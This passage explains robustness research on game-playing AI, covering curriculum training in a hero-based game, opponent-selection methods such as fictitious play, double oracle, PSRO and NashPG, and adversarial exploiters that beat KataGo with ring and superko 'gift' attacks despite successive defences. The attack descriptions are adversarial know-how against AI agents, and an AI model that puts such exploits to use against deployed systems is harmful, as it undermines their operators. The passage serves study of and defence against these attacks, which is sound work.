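During distillation, the student's own moves determined which situations came up. If it had only copied recordings of the specialists' games, it would have had no examples of how to recover from mistakes that specialists don't make. The student's rating ended slightly below the specialists'. It had by then practised all 40 heroes, but in only four of the more than 200 billion matchups, so the last phase had to prepare it for the rest.

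The researchers compared this curriculum with random lineups from the start, using 320 graphics processors and 35,000 ordinary processors for each method.

| Heroes | Method | Specialists | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | – | – | over 480 hours | over 480 hours |
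| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

The target was the rating of an agent trained on only ten heroes, since an agent can reach professional level quickly with such a small pool. After 480 hours with 40 heroes, the randomly trained agent was still 400 Elo points below the target. The Elo formula gives an agent about a 9% chance of beating an opponent rated 400 points higher. The specialists had not practised the lineup used to set the target, so the curriculum had no prior advantage with it.

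The curriculum cuts training time by a quarter with 20 heroes. With 40, training may fail without it, although random training might have caught up eventually. Training order may therefore also help explain why VGC-Bench's 64-team agent played the shared team worse than a specialist did.

In May 2020, the researchers put the 40-hero agent into the public version of the game for five days. Only top-ranked players could take part, but they could play as often as they liked, and winners received a title and in-game rewards. The agent won 97.7% of 642,047 games and lost 14,767. Some of those losses may have come from players with a plan they could repeat, as in OpenAI's Arena. Ratings and games against people don't show how the agent would do against a program trained to beat it.

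### Which opponents should an agent train against?

Some opponents are dangerous only with certain lineups. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that selects opponents and environments in pairs for this reason. In a card game or Pokémon, the lineups would be part of the environment. But most research has treated the choice of opponents as a separate problem.

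Several well-known methods share one loop. The program keeps a pool of policies and repeats these steps:

1. It gives each policy in the pool a weight.
2. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from the pool with those weights.
3. It adds the new policy to the pool.

Pure self-play puts all the weight on the newest policy, whereas fictitious play weights every policy equally. Double oracle has the policies in the pool play one another, builds a payoff matrix from the results and uses the matrix's Nash equilibrium as the weights. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the loop to games where nobody can calculate an exact best response. Reinforcement learning trains the new policy, simulated games fill in the matrix, and researchers can set the weights with any of these rules or another one.

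Suppose the pool for the X, Y, Z game starts with only X, and each new policy is an exact best response.

| Method | Opponent in round 1 | New policy | Opponent in round 2 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | X | Z | Z | Y |
| Fictitious play | X | Z | half X, half Z | Z |
| Double oracle | X | Z | Z | Y |

In round 1, every method must train against X, because the pool holds only X. In round 2, self-play trains against Z because Z is the newest policy. Double oracle also trains against Z, because Z beats X and the equilibrium between the two therefore gives X no weight. Fictitious play trains against an even mix of X and Z. Z wins 55% of games against that mix, compared with 45% for X and 37.5% for Y, so fictitious play adds Z again.

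After this, self-play keeps repeating the cycle. Fictitious play keeps adding Z until its pool has more than eight copies of Z and one X, at which point Y becomes the best response. The pool's average approaches the equilibrium slowly. Double oracle already has all three lineups in its pool. It calculates the weights 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, finds that no lineup wins more than 50% against that mix, and stops.

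Double oracle can finish so quickly because this game has only three options. In a large game, the pool may have to grow very large, and training finds only approximate best responses. If no training run finds the ring attack in Go, for example, that attack never enters the pool and the weights don't reflect it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that every round needs its own training run and that the final agent has to store or imitate the whole mixture, as in smooth fictitious play. In VGC-Bench, no single method came first for every number of teams, and exploiters beat nearly all the agents.

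### Exploiters as training partners

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained against exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Its training pool, called the league, contained these exploiters and the main agents, which were candidates for the final player. Some exploiters played only against the current main agents, and others played against the whole league. The main agents trained against all of them, and more often against the opponents they found hardest to beat.

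An exploiter is trained only to beat its target, so it can keep practising a plan that ordinary self-play would abandon, such as the ring attack. The main agent then has to learn to counter that plan. But league training can correct only the weaknesses that the exploiters find, and running many agents at once takes a lot of compute.

NashPG avoids the pool by keeping only the current policy and one older policy as a reference. It trains the current policy by self-play with a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty prevents sudden switches between options, but it also usually makes training settle somewhere other than the Nash equilibrium. NashPG therefore makes the result the new reference and trains again.

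We can follow two rounds of the exact version of this idea in the X, Y, Z game. Suppose the reference starts as an even mix, payoffs are chances of winning, and the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Mix | X | Y | Z | Best response wins | Divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56.7% | 0.25 |
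| After round 1 | 36% | 16% | 48% | 52.8% | 0.16 |
| After round 2 | 27% | 10% | 63% | 52.2% | 0.12 |
| Equilibrium | 11% | 22% | 67% | 50% | 0 |

The probability of Y moves the wrong way at first, but the whole mix gets closer to the equilibrium each round. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy's divergence from equilibrium shrinks every round until it reaches one. Their proof covers the version that solves each round exactly, but the practical version, which trains a neural network on sampled games, has no such guarantee.

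Yu and colleagues found that NashPG was about as exploitable as earlier methods of its kind, or less so, in Leduc poker and small versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. In Battleship and full-size two-player poker, they compared the methods by their winnings against one another. Head-to-head winnings are weaker evidence of robustness, as the two versions of PokaiTrainer showed.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

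Developers can also train an agent on an attack that has already beaten it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. They trained new exploiters against each defence, using the method previously used to find the ring attack on KataGo, and gave every exploiter 600 visits a move.

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence himself in December 2022. Since then, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions in which a ring attack is already under way. The share was one game in 1,250 at first and grew to a few in a thousand as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides of these positions, so it gets practice that normal self-play doesn't give it.

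With this defence in place, the original exploiter no longer won any games. But after Wang and colleagues trained that exploiter further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits a move. Tseng and colleagues' new ring exploiter won 65% at the same number of visits against the December 2023 version, which had received more than twice as much defensive training.

The researchers also started one exploiter from an early copy that had not yet learned to attack rings. It learned a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones. KataGo plays as if it can capture one back, but the superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, stones that KataGo had treated as dead survive. This exploiter won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman. It did less well when KataGo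 searched further.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, KataGo's developer suggests that this happens because the network has learned that the shape is always safe. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the superko rule usually doesn't matter and the gift does no harm. The network's predictions for the positions in the attack don't change when the superko rule does. Since the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

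In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another ring exploiter against the version from May 2024. It used larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already noticed. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the search. They began with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original ring exploiter, and repeated two steps nine times:

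1. KataGo trained until its win rate against the latest exploiter stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that exploiter and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget ordinary Go.
2. The exploiter trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo until it won most of its games or used up its computing budget.

Like AlphaStar's league, this procedure trains an agent against exploiters, but only one at a time. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against each new exploiter and kept beating the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these exploiters were poor Go players.

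The ninth exploiter then won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Even 42% is very high for a program that otherwise plays Go so badly.

That exploiter had trained against every intermediate version of KataGo, so the researchers also tested attackers that had not. One started from the early copy that had not yet learned ring attacks, but it still ended up attacking rings. It won 81% of its games against the defended KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which started from the finished ring exploiter, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when KataGo searched much further.

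The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original, undefended version won 66% of its games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues accepted this risk when they devoted far more training to attacks than KataGo's developer does.

### A different kind of network

Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can relate distant points directly. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

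For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits a move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring exploiter, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training against it, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits.

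The new program therefore had the same weakness, even though it used a different kind of network and had never learned from a convolutional program's games. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, which both programs share, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in a network that alternates convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, with transformer layers, which connect those patterns. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million games by strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring exploiter, starting from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The exploiter won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against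 the mixed one.

The mixed network also predicted the owner of each point on the board more accurately, so its evaluation of these rings seems to have improved. But Ju and colleagues tested it only against an old exploiter. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had already reduced that exploiter's win rate to zero, and new exploiters still succeeded afterward. An exploiter trained against the mixed network would be a much harder test.

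KataGo has continued to change. Its release notes, headed *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list a search option from April 2025 that makes the program examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game. This addresses the kind of mistake that the passing attack exploited. In May 2026, the developers added experimental support for training transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks. The company says that these networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither the notes nor the announcement reports a test against ring attacks. The experiment with the transformer program gives good reason to run one before assuming that the new networks are safe.

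### Why does the next ring attack still work?

To a person, the successful ring attacks look much alike, and so do the defences against them. The exploiter has a small group of stones inside the ring, and the defender can capture that group before the exploiter captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can do this almost every time. A program that had learned the rule of capturing the inside group first should be able to stop all these attacks, whatever the ring looks like.

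The defended programs appear to have learned something narrower. KataGo's developer describes many ways in which rings can differ. A ring can be large or small, and loosely or solidly connected. The stones inside it may be safe, dead or undecided. The groups can have different numbers of empty neighbouring points left before capture, and the ring may be in a capturing race with another group outside it. Just ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of ring.

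Ordinary fights in Go vary as much as rings do, but self-play produces ordinary fights constantly and rarely produces rings. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to rings. The hand-made positions cover some kinds of ring, but the network still makes mistakes in others.

An exploiter needs only one kind of attack that works. Once it starts winning, training rewards it for repeating that attack, so it doesn't look for others. The defender then practises against that attack and learns little about other attacks. In the nine rounds, the exploiters varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and KataGo did not learn a defence that covered the next variation.

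### Are successful attacks becoming more expensive?

The table shows how much computing each attack took, in days on one graphics processor. The extra training excludes the training of the exploiter that each one started from. The last column shows the total, including that earlier training, as a share of the computing that went into the program under attack. For the nine-round defence, the program's computing includes the exploiters used along the way.

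| Program under attack | Attack | Exploiter's win rate (visits) | Extra training | Total, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 days | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 days | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% (512) | 1,701 days | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 days | 9% |
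| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, ninth exploiter | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 5,114 days | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from early copy | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 days | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from original exploiter | 91% (512) | 211 days | 9% |
| Transformer program | ring | 78% (65,536) | 409 days | 467% |

The transformer program had trained for only 563 days, which explains the 467%.

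Some of these results give reason for optimism, since an attacker has to work harder than before to beat a defended program that searches deeply. Undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games to the original exploiter even with 10 million visits a move, whereas the KataGo that went through nine rounds lost only 4% to the exploiter from the early copy at 4,096 visits. That exploiter's results had levelled off despite more training. The ninth exploiter did much better, but it took the whole series to produce and needed over 5,000 days of extra training.

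Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computing. During the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues infer that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover every kind, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help defenders build that collection.

But the extra training used for the ring attacks on KataGo's official versions did not rise in this way. It fell from 1,155 days to 1,098 and then to 293, while the win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%. This doesn't prove that attacks are getting easier, because the researchers changed the training schedule and the last two exploiters built on the one from May 2023. Still, after KataGo had another year of defensive training, the next successful attack did not take more training than the one before. By comparison,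 KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,000 days, most of it on ordinary play.

The evidence from these programs better supports the pessimistic reading. Every defence stopped the attack it was trained against, but a new exploiter then won most of its games at some level of search that makes the program at least as strong as the best humans. Human experts could also carry out several of the new attacks. Raising the computing needed for an attack protects a program only if attackers can't obtain that much, and most of these attacks needed less than a sixth of the computing that had gone into their target.

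Tseng and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to train with PSRO or the learning method of the Stratego program DeepNash, either of which might discover ring attacks during training and learn to counter them. As the earlier PSRO example shows, the pool can contain an attack only after training has found it. Yu and colleagues cite a recent comparison in which DeepNash's method did worse than ordinary policy-gradient training on small games with hidden information.

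The other option is to let the program keep learning while people play against it. All the exploiters described here trained against a frozen opponent, and OpenAI Five didn't learn during Arena either. A program that changed after each defeat would be harder to beat repeatedly. This would help less with open-source software, because an attacker can freeze a private copy, train against it, and then win games until the public version has learned to counter the attack.
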